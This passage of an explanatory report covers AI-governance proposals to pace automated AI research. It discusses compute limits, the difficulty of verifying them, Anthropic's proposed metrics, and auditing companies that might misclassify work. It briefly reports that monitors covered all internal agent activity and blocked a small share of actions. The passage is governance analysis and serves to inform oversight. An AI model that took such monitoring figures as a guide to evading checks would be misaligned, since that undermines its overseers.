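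The Institute for Progress proposes that policymakers act only after automated AI research passes a risk threshold. They would then encourage companies to move resources from that research to inference and new applications, or to work that makes further automation safer. Using more compute to serve customers slows the leading companies but gives more people access to capable models, so the policy suits a government that worries more about rapid acceleration than about misuse.

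Limits on R&D compute are harder to check than limits on training runs, because researchers can describe almost any experiment in several ways. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary of capabilities work will stay fuzzy and prefer to define it too broadly rather than too narrowly. Lifland adds that auditors have to confirm both how a company used the chips they can see and that it has no others. The technology for checking workloads under an international treaty isn't ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert.

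### Anthropic's proposed measures

In September 2026, days after its chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown, Anthropic proposed three measures that every leading developer could publish: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. It also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access to internal systems and data as its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic wrote that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

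Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that AI led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August. Park (2026) reported in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most used internal platform. Monitors covered all agent activity and blocked 0.002% of actions, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week.

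A share of work is not enough to calculate a speedup. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. If AI also doubled the speed of the rest, research would be 2.7 times as fast. Anthropic uses an AI model to judge who led each piece of work. Park notes that before comparing developers, outsiders would need a common method and a check of that model's judgments, by a third party or with another company's model.

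Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI R&D compute during one week in July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) mentions that such figures could be used to reserve compute for safety and to limit the share that AI research agents receive. But one week is a small sample, and a percentage does not show how much the total grew, since safety's share could stay at 6% while capabilities research grew tenfold.

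Anthropic's financial disclosures contain some of the missing totals. If two thirds of the compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D, Anthropic spent about $5.9 billion on it in six months, compared with $4.1 billion in all of 2025. That would be growth of about 4× a year, the same as the long-run trend in its total compute spending. Tadepalli's explanation depends on R&D compute having grown faster than its old trend. The figures don't clearly support or refute this, because they include final training runs and measure dollars instead of computation. The third-quarter bill was more than twice the quarterly average of the first half, but higher prices or more customers could explain the increase.

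Inference compute is also hard to attribute because Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that it is unclear whether this compute belongs in the developer's total, because the developer earns money from it but may be unable to move it to research. Counting it would lower the R&D share even if research compute stayed the same.

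Companies would also have reasons to classify work favourably once a limit depended on the figures. In the web version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing compute allocations every two weeks, with descriptions of randomly chosen projects that the company did not count as capabilities work. They think their basic procedure would fail against a company trying to mislead auditors, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. In their example, non-capabilities R&D is only 4% of compute, so an error of that size could be larger than the whole category. It would matter less for checking whether capabilities work had fallen from 64% to 15%.
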